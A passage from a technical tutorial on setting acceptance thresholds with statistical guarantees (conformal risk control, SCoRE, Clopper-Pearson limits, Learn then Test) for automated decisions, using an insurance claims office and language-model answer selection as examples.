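Searching through the thresholds can then select one that meets the target only by chance. Suppose every claim has a 20% chance of a loss of 1, whatever its score, and the target is 0.1. The true loss per accepted case is 0.2 at every threshold, so the office can meet the target only by accepting nothing. But the past claim with the lowest score has an 80% chance of no loss, so at least 80% of calibration sets contain a threshold that seems to meet the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the loss can rise as the threshold becomes more cautious, the expected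 loss under conformal risk control can be arbitrarily close to the maximum.

They also describe a repair that replaces each loss with the highest value it takes at the current setting or any more cautious one. This works well when the loss is nearly monotone, but it is useless for controlling the average loss over accepted claims. The office expresses that target as an ordinary expectation by counting L − β for an accepted claim and 0 for a reviewed one, and requiring the mean to be at most 0. Safe accepted claims contribute negative amounts that offset the risky ones. The repair turns every negative amount into 0, so nothing can offset any loss and the office sends every claim to review.

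### SCoRE and the average loss in a batch

In March 2026, Bai and Jin published SCoRE, a method that bounds the expected batch average instead. This measure counts a batch with no accepted claims as zero, so rare lucky runs worsen it less than they worsen the loss per accepted case.

SCoRE gives each new claim a *risk-adjusted e-value*, a non-negative number E such that

E[L · E] ≤ 1.

A high value of E is evidence that the loss is low. An E-certificate can also be written in terms of R = 1/E, so accepting a claim when E ≥ 1/β is the same as accepting it when R ≤ β. This rule keeps the loss from accepted claims at or below β per case seen.

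For a batch of m claims, SCoRE uses e-BH, a procedure that Wang and Ramdas published in 2022 for testing many hypotheses at once. The office finds the largest k for which at least k claims have

E ≥ m/(βk),

and accepts those claims. Suppose a batch has five claims and β = 0.1, so the cut-off is 50/k.

| k | k-th highest e-value | Cut-off | At or above the cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50 | No |
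| 2 | 26 | 25 | Yes |
| 3 | 18 | 16.7 | Yes |
| 4 | 11 | 12.5 | No |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | No |

The office accepts the first three claims. The claim with an e-value of 30 would not pass by itself, but the cut-off falls as more claims have strong evidence.

This works because E is at least m/(βk) for every accepted claim, so the loss on that claim is at most L · E · βk/m. Averaging over the k accepted claims cancels k, so their average loss is at most β/m times the sum of L · E over the whole batch. Each of the m terms in that sum has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected average loss is at most β. This bound holds however the losses in the batch depend on one another.

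### Building the e-values from past claims

Take a new claim and the n past ones, and pick a threshold in a way that ignores which claim is new. Each claim under the threshold accounts for some share of their summed loss. These shares add up to 1 (or to 0 if there is no loss), so by exchangeability the new claim's expected share is at most 1/(n + 1). Multiplying the share by n + 1 gives an expected value of at most 1. Dividing by the new claim's own loss then gives its e-value,

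E = (n + 1) / (summed loss under the threshold, including the new claim),

or 0 if the new claim is above the threshold. The office does not know the new claim's loss, so SCoRE considers every value from 0 to 1 and keeps the smallest resulting E.

SCoRE estimates the average loss among accepted claims and sets the threshold as high as the target allows. The estimate is the summed loss per calibration claim divided by the share of the batch under the threshold. With 99 past claims, ten new ones and β = 0.1, the summed loss, including the new claim's, must not exceed the number of new claims under the threshold.

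Suppose the past losses sum to 2.5 at the score of the fourth-safest new claim. Adding a loss of 1 for any one of the four safest claims brings the sum to 3.5, which is within the limit of 4. At the fifth claim's score, the past losses sum to 5.2, and at each later claim's score they exceed the number of new claims up to that point. The four safest claims then have e-values of at least 100/4 = 25, and the other six have e-values of 0. The e-BH cut-off for k = 4 is 10/(0.1 × 4) = 25, so the office accepts all four. If only one claim in the batch were promising, it would need an e-value of 100.

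The e-BH step often leaves part of the budget unused, because an e-value far above the cut-off counts no more than one that just reaches it. Bai and Jin use more of the budget by dividing the e-values by a random number between 0 and 1. With a fixed cut-off, a claim with half the required e-value would then pass half the time. They prove that the bound still holds whether the office draws one number for the whole batch or one per claim, but two runs on the same batch can accept different claims.

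### Yes-or-no losses

If an assessment is either right or wrong, the threshold rule only has to count past errors. The fraction

(1 + number of wrong past assessments that score no higher) / (n + 1)

is a *conformal p-value*, and the office accepts the new claim if it is at most β. This is *conformal selection*, which Jin and Candès developed for problems like the search for active molecules. For a batch, they apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure: find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most βk/m, and accept the k claims with the smallest p-values.

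Bai and Jin prove that SCoRE selects the same claims as conformal selection if it sets the unknown loss to 1 instead of searching over all values from 0 to 1. Without that change, it never selects more. An office with yes-or-no losses therefore gains nothing from the general version.

*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal p-values to decide which machine-generated labels to keep in a dataset. The method compares each new label only with the n₀ wrong labels in the calibration set, so the p-value's denominator is n₀ + 1. It then multiplies the Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off by (n + 1)/(n₀ + 1). The factor n₀ + 1 cancels because it appears in both the p-value and the cut-off, so the method is the same as conformal selection apart from a random adjustment to the p-values.

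The correction makes a large difference when the model is accurate, because the uncorrected procedure keeps the expected error rate below the target β times the share of wrong labels. If a model is wrong 21% of the time, a target of 10% effectively becomes 2%. Huang and colleagues tested this with the language model Qwen3-32B on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, using 1,000 calibration questions and 1,000 repetitions. The corrected procedure accepted 72% of the answers at an average error rate of 10.0%, and kept 83% of the correct answers. The uncorrected procedure kept only 13% of them, with an error rate of 1.6%. On a set of medical exam questions, where the same model was wrong a third of the time, the corrected procedure accepted 38% of answers at the same target.

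### SCoRE in simulations and hospital data

Bai and Jin ran simulations with 1,000 calibration cases and 100 test cases, repeating each setting 100 times. They used two ways of generating data, three kinds of loss, and budgets from 0.05 to 0.5. The loss from accepted cases, per case seen, stayed just within the budget throughout. The batch average also stayed within its target, but it was well below it in the version without random numbers. That gap narrowed with more calibration cases and with losses closer to yes-or-no.

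For comparison, they set thresholds with *concentration bounds*, which add a safety margin to the average calibration loss to allow for chance. These thresholds also kept losses within the budget but accepted far fewer cases, because the margin is larger. At 95% confidence with 1,000 cases, Hoeffding's inequality requires a margin of about 0.039 for a single threshold and more for a search over many thresholds, while the conformal rule adds 1/1,001. The comparison is somewhat unequal, because concentration bounds are meant to hold for nearly every calibration set, not only on average.

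In the intensive-care application, Bai and Jin sought to identify which predictions of a patient's length of stay a hospital could rely on. They sampled 10,000 records from a public database and used half to train the predictor. They split the rest into 3,000 to train a risk score, 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. The loss was the squared prediction error, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Both the accepted loss per patient seen and the batch average were close to their targets.

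Rescaling can rule out small budgets when a few errors could be very large. If the worst possible error were 30 days, for instance, the largest squared error would be 900. The rule would then assign a loss of 900 to each new patient, so with 1,000 past patients it could not meet a budget below about 0.9 squared days per patient seen.

The radiology application used much less data. A model wrote reports on chest X-rays, and the loss was a weighted count of findings that the report missed or wrongly included, compared with an expert's report. Bai and Jin split 600 images into 100 for tuning measures of the model's uncertainty, 200 for training the risk score, 100 for calibration and 200 for testing. Over 100 random splits, SCoRE again kept both kinds of loss near their targets. However, the program CheXbert extracted the findings from both reports, so the guarantee covers only the disagreement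 that CheXbert measures. A serious error outside its 14 categories would not count toward the loss.

### Stable thresholds

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* instead keeps the obvious rule for the loss per accepted case and measures how large its error can be, based on how much the threshold depends on any one case. The method removes each of n + 1 cases in turn and compares the removed case's loss under the threshold set from the other n cases with its loss under the threshold set from all n + 1. If the first loss exceeds the second by at most some *slack* on average, the expected loss on a new case exceeds the expected loss under the full-data threshold by at most that slack. For losses that never rise as the threshold becomes more cautious, the slack of conformal risk control is zero.

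For yes-or-no losses, the slack depends on how many places the threshold can move in the ranked list when one case drops out. It is at most

2 · max(β, 1 − β) · E[K] / (n + 1),

where K is the largest such move. K is small if the running error rate crosses the target once and then moves clearly away. It can be large if the error rate stays near the target over a long stretch of the list.

The paper adds this slack directly to the target error rate. But its loss is an average over all cases, including those that the rule does not accept, so the slack has to be divided by the acceptance rate p:

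error rate among accepted cases ≤ β + slack/p.

The useless score with a 20% error rate shows why the slack must be divided by p, the share of cases accepted. As the calibration set grows, the slack shrinks towards zero, but the error rate among accepted cases stays at 20%, above the 10% target. Because p also shrinks, slack/p does not approach zero.

In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%, resampling the calibration set gave an estimated slack of 0.006. The uncorrected rule had an accuracy just below 90%, and tightening the target by the slack brought it just above. The slack should properly be divided by the fraction of images accepted, which would make it 0.012 if the rule accepted half of them. The paper doesn't prove that estimates made by resampling are reliable.

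For general bounded losses, the paper restricts the threshold to a grid of evenly spaced values and assumes that the cases are independent and that some setting has zero loss. With 999 cases and a grid of 100 steps, its formula bounds the excess at about 0.075, several times the office's budget of 0.02.

### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, give up any guarantee for a particular sample size. They go through past answers from most to least confident, adding 1 − β for each wrong answer and subtracting β for each right one. The running total must stay below zero by a small margin at every step, which rules out thresholds that meet the target only because of a lucky run of right answers later in the list. In the limit of a large calibration set, the error rate among accepted answers is at most β, provided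 the acceptance rate does not shrink to zero.

The margin in the published rule is too large for the rule to work as described. At β = 0.15, a correct first answer lowers the total by 0.15, but the margin is about 0.85. The rule therefore accepts nothing unless at least six answers tie for the highest confidence. The experiments accepted about half of all answers, so they must have used a different version of the rule for scores without ties.

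In tests with two small open-weight language models and a target error rate of 0.15, the average error rate was 0.143 on questions about a passage and 0.138 on medical exam questions. The method accepted 46% of answers to the passage questions and 59% of answers to the medical questions, about seven percentage points more than an exact binomial confidence bound allowed. On the passage questions, the error rate exceeded the target in 26% of random splits with 100 calibration answers and in 12% with 1,500.

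### Selecting first and calibrating afterwards

The difficulty with the loss per accepted case comes from using one threshold both to select cases and to control their loss. In *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Xu, Guo and Wei (2026) separate these steps by first fixing the share of cases to accept and then adjusting how specific the answers are for those cases.

In the first stage, the office pools the scores of the past claims and the new one, without looking at any losses, and accepts, say, the safest 70%. Every claim has the same influence on the cut-off, so swapping the new claim with an accepted past claim changes neither the cut-off nor which claims are accepted. Xu and colleagues prove that the accepted claims are therefore still exchangeable. If the past claims alone set the cut-off, the new claim would have a different role and this argument would fail.

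In the second stage, the office applies conformal risk control to the accepted past claims only. The method needs a loss that falls as the answer becomes less specific, so it works with a range of payouts, which can be widened to make missing the right amount less likely, but not with a single payout. The expected loss per accepted case is then at most β, with no division by the acceptance rate. The calibration set has to be larger, because it must now contain at least 1/β − 1 accepted claims. For β = 0.02 and an acceptance rate of 10%, the office needs about 490 past claims instead of 49.

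The exact method recomputes the threshold for every new case. Xu and colleagues also describe a version with fixed thresholds, which adds safety margins and requires independently drawn cases. They tested both on retinal photographs that doctors had graded on a five-point scale of disease severity. With a target loss of 0.1, the fixed version averaged a loss of about 0.094, but its answers listed 2.6 of the five grades on average.

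## Setting a threshold that holds with high probability

An office that will use one threshold for years may prefer a guarantee that holds with high probability to one that holds on average. Such a guarantee means that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the threshold's loss per accepted case is at most β. It requires old and new claims to be independent draws from one distribution, but the office can then bound this loss directly, even with a calibration set of modest size.

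### The exact limit for right-or-wrong decisions

Suppose each assessment is either right or wrong, and the office fixes a threshold before it looks at any past losses. The past claims under that threshold are then independent draws from the distribution of claims the office would accept, and each was assessed wrongly with the same unknown probability. If *a* past claims fall under the threshold, the number of errors among them follows a binomial distribution.

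Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the exact limit for this case in 1934. After k errors in a accepted claims, the *Clopper-Pearson* upper limit is the error rate b at which k or fewer errors would have probability exactly δ:

Σ (from j = 0 to k) (a choose j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(a−j) = δ.

Any higher error rate would make so few errors even less likely. The limit falls below the true rate with probability at most δ, whatever the true rate is.

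With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)^a = δ. To certify an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, the office then needs 0.95^a ≤ 0.05, which requires at least 59 accepted claims. It needs 93 if there is one error, 124 if there are two, and 153 if there are three. Two errors in 200 accepted claims give an upper limit of about 3.1%, roughly three times the observed rate.

The table shows how many accepted claims the office needs if none of them is wrong.

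| Error rate to certify | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 135 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% little more than doubles the number of claims needed, while lowering the error rate from 5% to 1% multiplies it by five.

### Trying several thresholds and keeping the best

The office rarely knows a good threshold in advance. It might compute the limit for the 59, 93, 124 and 153 past claims with the lowest scores, and use the largest group whose limit is at most 5%. Suppose the score is useless and every claim has just over a 5% chance of being wrong. Each group passes by luck about 5% of the time, but at least one of the four passes 10.6% of the time. The office would therefore choose a threshold with a risk above 5% more than twice as often as δ allows.

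This figure is lower because the groups overlap. If the office compared 20 unrelated rules, each with its own past claims, at least one would pass by luck 64% of the time.

**Dividing δ.** The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, works for any set of thresholds:

1. Fix N thresholds before looking at the losses.
2. Compute the exact limit for each one, using δ/N instead of δ.
3. Use the highest threshold whose limit is at most β.

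The chance that any of the N limits is too low is at most N × δ/N = δ. With 100 thresholds and δ = 5%, each limit needs 99.95% confidence, and the number of error-free claims needed to certify an error rate of at most 5% rises from 59 to 149. The correction is stricter than necessary when neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same claims, because their limits tend to be too low at the same time.

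**Binary search.** Geifman and El-Yaniv test only a few of the candidates:

1. Sort the m past claims by score, and let k be log₂ m, rounded up.
2. Take the middle of the remaining range as the threshold and compute its exact limit, using δ/k.
3. If the limit is below β, continue with higher thresholds, and otherwise with lower ones.
4. Stop after k steps.

With 1,000 past claims there are ten steps, and 104 error-free claims are enough to certify a limit of 5%. The published algorithm returns the last threshold it tried and the limit for that threshold. That limit may be above β, so the office should keep the highest threshold that passed.

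The proof treats the thresholds as fixed, although each one depends on the results of earlier steps. The result still holds if the true error rate never falls as the threshold rises. The search goes wrong when it first passes an unsafe threshold. Before then, it must have failed every unsafe threshold it tried and passed every safe one, because failing a safe one would have confined it to the safe range for the rest of the search. It has therefore followed the same path as an error-free search, which contains at most k thresholds. If the true error rate can fall as the threshold rises, this argument fails, and the office should divide δ among all the candidates.

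The original 2017 experiments used about 25,000 ImageNet photographs to set the threshold and a similar number to test it, with δ = 0.001. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier at the time, judged only on its best guess for each photograph.

| Target error rate | Share of test images accepted | Error rate among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 48.8% | 4.7% |
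| 10% | 65.0% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 86.8% | 19.6% |

All of these error rates are within their targets, but the published limits look too low for 99.9% confidence. The paper's best-known result is a 2% guarantee that allows the network five guesses. Its threshold accepted 59.4% of the calibration images with an error rate of 1.81%, or about 270 errors in 14,800 images. The exact limit for those counts is about 2.2% at 99.9% confidence, and 2.3% after dividing δ among 15 steps. The published limit of 2.0% holds with only about 95% confidence. The error rate on the test images was 1.89%, which met the target.

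**Fixed-order testing.** Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, treat each threshold as a hypothesis, "the loss at this threshold exceeds β", which the calibration data may reject. If the office puts the thresholds in order beforehand, it doesn't have to divide δ at all:

1. List the thresholds from strictest to loosest before looking at the losses.
2. Compute the exact limit for each in turn, using the full δ.
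3. Stop at the first threshold whose limit exceeds β, and use the one before it.

The office can end up with an unsafe threshold only if it passes the first unsafe one on the list. Because the list is fixed, that is one particular threshold, and the chance of passing it is at most δ. The argument works even if the true error rate goes up and down along the list.

The order in which thresholds are tested affects how many claims the office accepts. The strictest thresholds accept too few past claims to pass, and a failure at the start ends the search. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 calibration images in their ImageNet experiment, which used a target of 15% and δ = 0.1. A threshold that accepts 25 images passes if at most one is an error. A threshold with no errors needs 15 accepted images to pass, and would have needed 57 if they had divided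 δ among their 1,001 candidates.

An office that is unsure where to start on the list can choose several starting points and divide δ among only those. With five starting points, certifying an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence takes 90 error-free claims, compared with 149 when δ is divided among 100 separate thresholds. The same guarantee covers every threshold that passes, so the office can choose among them by any other criterion, even one computed from the same data.

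### When losses are not simply right or wrong

Many losses fall between 0 and 1, as when a payout is slightly too high. The exact binomial limit doesn't apply to these losses, but several other limits do. They all require independent claims and a known maximum loss, and they differ in how much of the data they use.

*Hoeffding's inequality* uses only the mean loss and the range. For *a* accepted claims, the limit is the mean plus √(ln(1/δ) / (2*a*)). This limit doesn't tighten when the losses vary little, so it is often loose. Even if every accepted claim has a loss of zero, certifying a limit of 5% at 95% confidence takes 600 accepted claims.

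*Empirical Bernstein* bounds also use the sample standard deviation s. The usual version adds to the mean

s · √(2 ln(2/δ) / a) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(a − 1)).

When losses vary little the first term is small. The second term does not depend on the variation, and it dominates in small samples.

*Betting* bounds use every individual loss. To test whether the true mean could be b, the office bets that it is lower. It starts with £1 and, after each accepted claim, multiplies its money by 1 + s(b − L), where L is the loss on that claim and s is a stake between 0 and 1, fixed in advance. If the true mean is b or more, the final sum has an expected value of at most £1. This makes it an e-value, so it reaches £20 at most 5% of the time. The office can rule out every b for which the final sum reaches £20, and the smallest such b is its limit.

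Suppose 400 past claims score below a fixed threshold. Of these, 360 have no loss and 40 have a loss of 0.3 each. The mean loss is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.09.

| Method | 95% limit on the mean loss |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.091 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.064 |
| Hoeffding-Bentkus | 0.053 |
| Betting, stake of 0.5 | 0.047 |
| Betting, stake of 1 | 0.042 |

The Hoeffding-Bentkus bound, which *Learn then Test* uses for bounded losses, combines a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality with a binomial tail and uses only the mean loss. For comparison, 12 errors in 400 right-or-wrong claims also give a mean loss of 0.03, and the exact limit is 0.048. The betting limit with the larger stake is lower because losses of 0.3 vary less than losses of 1.

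If the losses have no maximum, none of these bounds applies. In that case, *Learn then Test* relies on a large-sample normal approximation, which gives no guarantee at any finite sample size.

### When the office accepts few claims

These limits depend on the number of accepted past claims, not on the size of the whole calibration set. If the office accepts 10% of claims, it needs about 590 past claims to get 59 accepted ones. The next table shows the exact 95% limit when 2% of the accepted claims are wrong.

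| Accepted past claims | Errors | 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 2 | 6.2% |
| 200 | 4 | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.9% |

With a target of 5%, the office could use the threshold in the last two rows but not in the first two, although the observed error rate is the same.

A good threshold often fails the test when few past claims score below it. If the true error rate is 2% and 59 past claims score below the threshold, the office can certify a rate of at most 5% only if none of them is wrong, which happens 30% of the time. With 200 such claims the threshold passes 63% of the time, and with 300 about 85%. When no threshold passes, the office sends every claim to review. This keeps the promise because no claims are accepted, but it makes the automated system useless.

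Fixed-order testing is especially sensitive to this. A list that starts at 59 accepted claims would stop immediately in 70% of cases, even if a looser threshold later in the list would have passed easily. Starting at 200 or 300 is usually better, if the score still separates good claims from bad ones at that point.

### Certifying the acceptance rate and the benefit as well

Yu and Liu's certificate, from June 2026, bounds the loss per accepted case, the acceptance rate and the utility together, with one δ. It allows two thresholds, one that decides whether to accept and one that changes the output itself, for example how many labels an image classifier lists. The office proceeds as follows:

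1. Train the predictor and the risk score on one part of the data. Use a second part to choose a list of candidate settings, the budget β and a minimum acceptance rate. Keep a third part untouched.
2. On the third part, compute three limits for every setting: an upper limit on the mean of Q(L − β), an exact lower limit on the acceptance rate, and a lower limit on the utility.
3. Keep the settings for which the upper limit is at most 0 and the lower limit on acceptance is at least the minimum.
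4. Among those, use the setting with the highest lower limit on utility. If none is left, report that no setting qualifies.

Bounding the mean of Q(L − β), instead of the loss per accepted case, avoids dividing one uncertain estimate by another. The upper limit is an empirical Bernstein bound, so it is tighter when Q(L − β) varies little, as it does when the office accepts few claims.

The cases must be independent and the loss must have a known maximum, but the loss need not fall as the thresholds become stricter. The third part of the data must contain at least 32 · ln(32m/δ) / π cases, where m is the number of settings and π is the minimum acceptance rate. With 35 settings and δ = 0.05, this is about 32,000 cases for a minimum acceptance rate of 1% and 3,200 for 10%.

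Yu and Liu tested the method on ImageNet with 33,000 certification images, a budget of 0.05 and a minimum acceptance rate of 1%. The highest acceptance rate they could certify was 27.5% with the weakest of three classifiers and 82.9% with the strongest. A basic Hoeffding bound certified nothing because dividing by the minimum acceptance rate raised its margin to 1.05, more than the largest possible loss. A better Hoeffding bound, which divides by a lower bound on the actual acceptance rate, reached the same highest acceptance rates but certified fewer settings, 7 instead of 21 for the weakest classifier and 27 instead of 33 for the other two.

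The comparison was more favourable on COCO, a set of everyday photographs. The model labelled every pixel, and the loss was the share it got wrong, which varied little between accepted images. With 4,000 certification images and a budget of 0.10, the median certified acceptance rate was 22.1%, while the Hoeffding bound certified nothing. One of the 30 random splits had no qualifying setting.

On a third dataset, ADE20K, the Hoeffding bound certified higher acceptance rates than the Bernstein bound, by 4.3 percentage points with one model and 10.7 with another. The loss was yes-or-no, and only 1,500 images were available, while the theorem requires about 2,700. With so few images, the second term of the Bernstein bound cancelled that bound's advantage. Yu and Liu also note that betting bounds and simpler Bernstein bounds can be tighter for an office that only needs to limit the loss.

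The certificate's guarantees about utility vary more in strength. The lower limit on the chosen setting's utility always holds within the stated δ, as does the limit on how far that utility falls below that of the best certified setting. A third guarantee compares the chosen setting with good settings that the method may have failed to certify. This guarantee was vacuous in the main COCO experiment because it required a margin of about 0.71 and the budget was 0.10.

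### Accepting answers from language models

A service that shows a language model's answer only when its uncertainty is low has the same problem as the claims office. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) applies the exact binomial limit, or Hoeffding's, to the error rate among accepted answers. It uses δ = 0.05 and looks for the highest threshold at which this limit is within the target.

The paper describes this search in two ways. Its formula requires every lower threshold to pass too, which is a form of fixed-order testing. But the lowest thresholds accept only a few answers, and a single correct answer gives a limit of 95%, so the formula, followed literally, accepts nothing unless many answers tie for the lowest uncertainty. Elsewhere the paper takes the highest threshold that passes, which needs a correction for trying many thresholds. A service could repair the method by choosing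 in advance a starting threshold that accepts enough answers.

On multiple-choice common-sense questions, with Qwen2.5-14B and a target error rate of 15%, COIN accepted 85% of the correct answers, while an earlier method based on conformal p-values accepted 49%. These figures are averages over 100 random splits, and a split counts as zero if its test error exceeded the target. With Vicuna-13B and a target of 25%, the Hoeffding version scored 92% and the exact version 79%. This is odd because Hoeffding's limit is never below the exact one, so it cannot allow a higher threshold on the same data. The scoring probably explains the result, since the Hoeffding version exceeds the target less often and so has fewer zeros in its average.

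An overlapping group of researchers then proposed a less cautious rule. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, use the highest threshold at which

errors + 1 ≤ β × number of accepted answers.

At a target of 5%, the rule requires 20 accepted answers when none are wrong, while the exact limit requires 59. With two errors, the rule requires 60 and the exact limit 124. The paper presents the rule as a guarantee on average, meaning that over repeated calibration sets, an accepted answer is wrong with probability at most β.

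The proof has a gap because it assumes that the calibration answers and the new one are interchangeable, although only the calibration answers determine the threshold. Lin and Dong point out that the usual conformal argument does not cover this rule, because the rule's loss can increase or decrease as the threshold rises.

The guarantee fails for the useless score from the previous section, where the error rate is 20% and the target is 10%. The ten calibration answers with the lowest uncertainty are all correct about 11% of the time (0.8^10). When they are, the rule finds a threshold, and 20% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

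When the scores were informative, LEC's error rates stayed close to their targets. On the common-sense questions with a target of 5%, one model's error rate averaged 4.97% over 500 random splits, so many individual splits probably exceeded the target. The table shows the share of correct answers that each method accepted on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, with about 4,000 calibration questions.

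| Model and target error rate | LEC | Exact limit | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, 5% | none | none | none |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 5% | 27% | 24% | none |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 5% | 49% | 39% | none |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 5% | 72% | 62% | none |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 5% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 10% | 60% | 52% | 39% |

These models are old, but the pattern should carry over to newer ones. The choice of limit matters most when the target is well below the model's overall error rate, because the rule then has to be selective, and hardly matters when the model already meets the target on nearly every question.

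LEC can also pass a question to a second model when the first is too uncertain. On the common-sense questions at a 5% target, Qwen2.5-3B alone answered 20.3%, and adding Llama-3.1-8B raised this to 33.9%. The two models' thresholds have to be set together, using errors from the whole system, because setting each one separately at the same target did not reliably keep the combined error rate within it.

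### When the stricter guarantee is worth its cost

An insurer with 200 branches, each of which sets its own threshold from its own past claims, may care only about total losses. A guarantee that holds on average is then enough, because branches with lucky calibration sets offset those with unlucky ones. The same is true of an office that resets its threshold every week from fresh data. An office that sets one threshold for several years, or that has promised a regulator a particular error rate, depends on a single calibration set, so the high-probability guarantee is closer to what it needs.

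How much harder a high-probability guarantee is to meet than an average one depends on which loss the office bounds. For the accepted loss per case seen, the average guarantee is much easier to meet. With a budget of 0.02, the conformal threshold rule can start to accept claims with 49 past cases, while an exact limit at 95% confidence needs 149, even if no accepted past claim was wrong. In SCoRE's simulations, methods using concentration bounds also accepted far fewer cases.

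For the loss per accepted case, the saving is less certain, because the average guarantee also needs a margin. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) study losses that can rise or fall with the threshold. They prove that when the office chooses among m thresholds using n past cases, the expected loss can exceed the target by order √(ln m / n). With 100 thresholds and 1,000 cases, this is about 0.07 before any constant factor. Hoeffding's inequality, with δ = 0.05 divided among the same 100 thresholds, gives a margin of 0.06 for an average over all 1,000 cases. The margin in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* can be much smaller, but only if the threshold is stable.

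An office that wants to bound the loss per accepted case for a general score may therefore give up little by requiring the bound to hold with high probability. With several thousand accepted past claims, the exact limit is also close to the observed error rate. For example, if 100 of 5,000 claims are errors, the observed rate is 2% and the 95% limit is 2.4%. With a few dozen claims, the office may be unable to certify any useful target, and collecting more audited claims will probably help more than switching bounds.

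## Choosing a risk score that lets more decisions through

An office can use calibration data to keep its losses within a budget with any risk score, but a better score lets it accept more claims for the same loss. Researchers compare scores with a *risk-coverage curve*, which plots the loss per accepted case against the acceptance rate, or *coverage*.

### Drawing a risk-coverage curve

The office sorts its past claims by score, lowest first, and computes the running average of their losses. Suppose it has ten past claims, and the system got three of them wrong, with a loss of 1 each. Scores A and B order the claims identically, except that B gives its lowest score to a wrong assessment that A ranks sixth.

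| Claims accepted | Loss on the latest claim (A) | Average loss (A) | Loss on the latest claim (B) | Average loss (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |

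With no allowance for chance, a limit of 0.1 on the loss per accepted claim lets the office accept five claims with score A and none with score B. A limit of 0.15 lets it accept eight with either score. A limit of 0.1 per claim seen also allows eight with either score, because it permits one wrong assessment among the ten, wherever it falls in the order. Confident errors therefore reduce the number of accepted claims most when the office has a strict limit on the loss per accepted claim.

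The *area under the curve* summarises a score in one number. Here it is the mean of the ten averages, which is 0.10 for A and 0.32 for B. A perfect order would give 0.06, and a random order would give 0.30 on average. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) rescales the area so that a perfect order gets 0 and a random order gets 1 on average, which gives 0.13 for A and 1.10 for B.

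Another common summary, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right assessment has a lower risk score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A random score would get 0.5, while A gets 0.90 and B gets 0.67. B looks useful by this measure, but the office could not accept any assessments using B at the stricter limit.

### Ranking by risk and reward

Some claims are worth more to automate than others. Accepting a storm-damage claim might save a site visit, while a windscreen claim saves a few minutes. Let l(x) be the expected loss from accepting a claim with features x, and r(x) the expected reward. Bai and Jin worked out which ranking gives the highest total reward within a budget.

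If the budget β limits the accepted loss per case seen, the office should rank claims by l(x)/r(x), the loss per unit of reward. If it accepted claims with a ratio of 0.5 while rejecting others with a ratio of 0.3, it could swap some of the first for some of the second and get more reward for the same loss.

If β limits the average loss per accepted claim, the office should rank claims by (l(x) − β)/r(x). The average loss is at most β exactly when the sum of L − β over the accepted claims is at most zero. A claim with an expected loss below β therefore adds to the allowance, and a claim with an expected loss above β uses up l(x) − β of it. The office should accept every claim with an expected loss below β, then use the allowance for the remaining claims that bring the most reward per unit of allowance.

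With β = 0.1, the two rules order these claims differently:

| Claim | l(x) | r(x) | l(x)/r(x) | (l(x) − β)/r(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windscreen | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Luggage | 0.12 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Storm damage | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Under the budget per case seen, the storm claim comes first, because it brings ten times the reward of the windscreen claim for four times the loss. Under the limit per accepted case, the windscreen claim comes first. Two windscreen claims create an allowance of 0.10, which is just enough to accept one storm claim, since the three average (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.10. The same allowance would cover five luggage claims, but with only half the storm claim's reward. Ranking by expected loss alone would put the storm claim last.

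If every claim brings the same reward, both rules rank by expected loss. Bai and Jin prove their results for independent cases and very large samples. The optimal rankings also require the true l(x) and r(x), which an office can only estimate.

The choice of ranking made little difference on real data. In one test, Bai and Jin selected drug candidates from 906 molecules. The loss was the cost of developing a molecule that turned out to be inactive, and the reward was higher for molecules unlike those in a reference set. Including the reward in the ranking changed the total reward only slightly. They found no significant difference for automated X-ray reports either, probably because dividing by the predicted reward hardly changed the order. In simulations, however, ranking by risk and reward tended to earn more reward, while ranking by predicted loss accepted more cases.

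### When the fallback can also go wrong

Human reviewers may struggle with the same claims as the automated system, so sending them those claims may achieve little. Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026) allow for this in *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*. They start from an existing decision rule, the *baseline*, and look for the rule that agrees with it as often as possible while keeping the probability of a serious loss at or below β. A loss is serious if it reaches a cutoff that the user sets.

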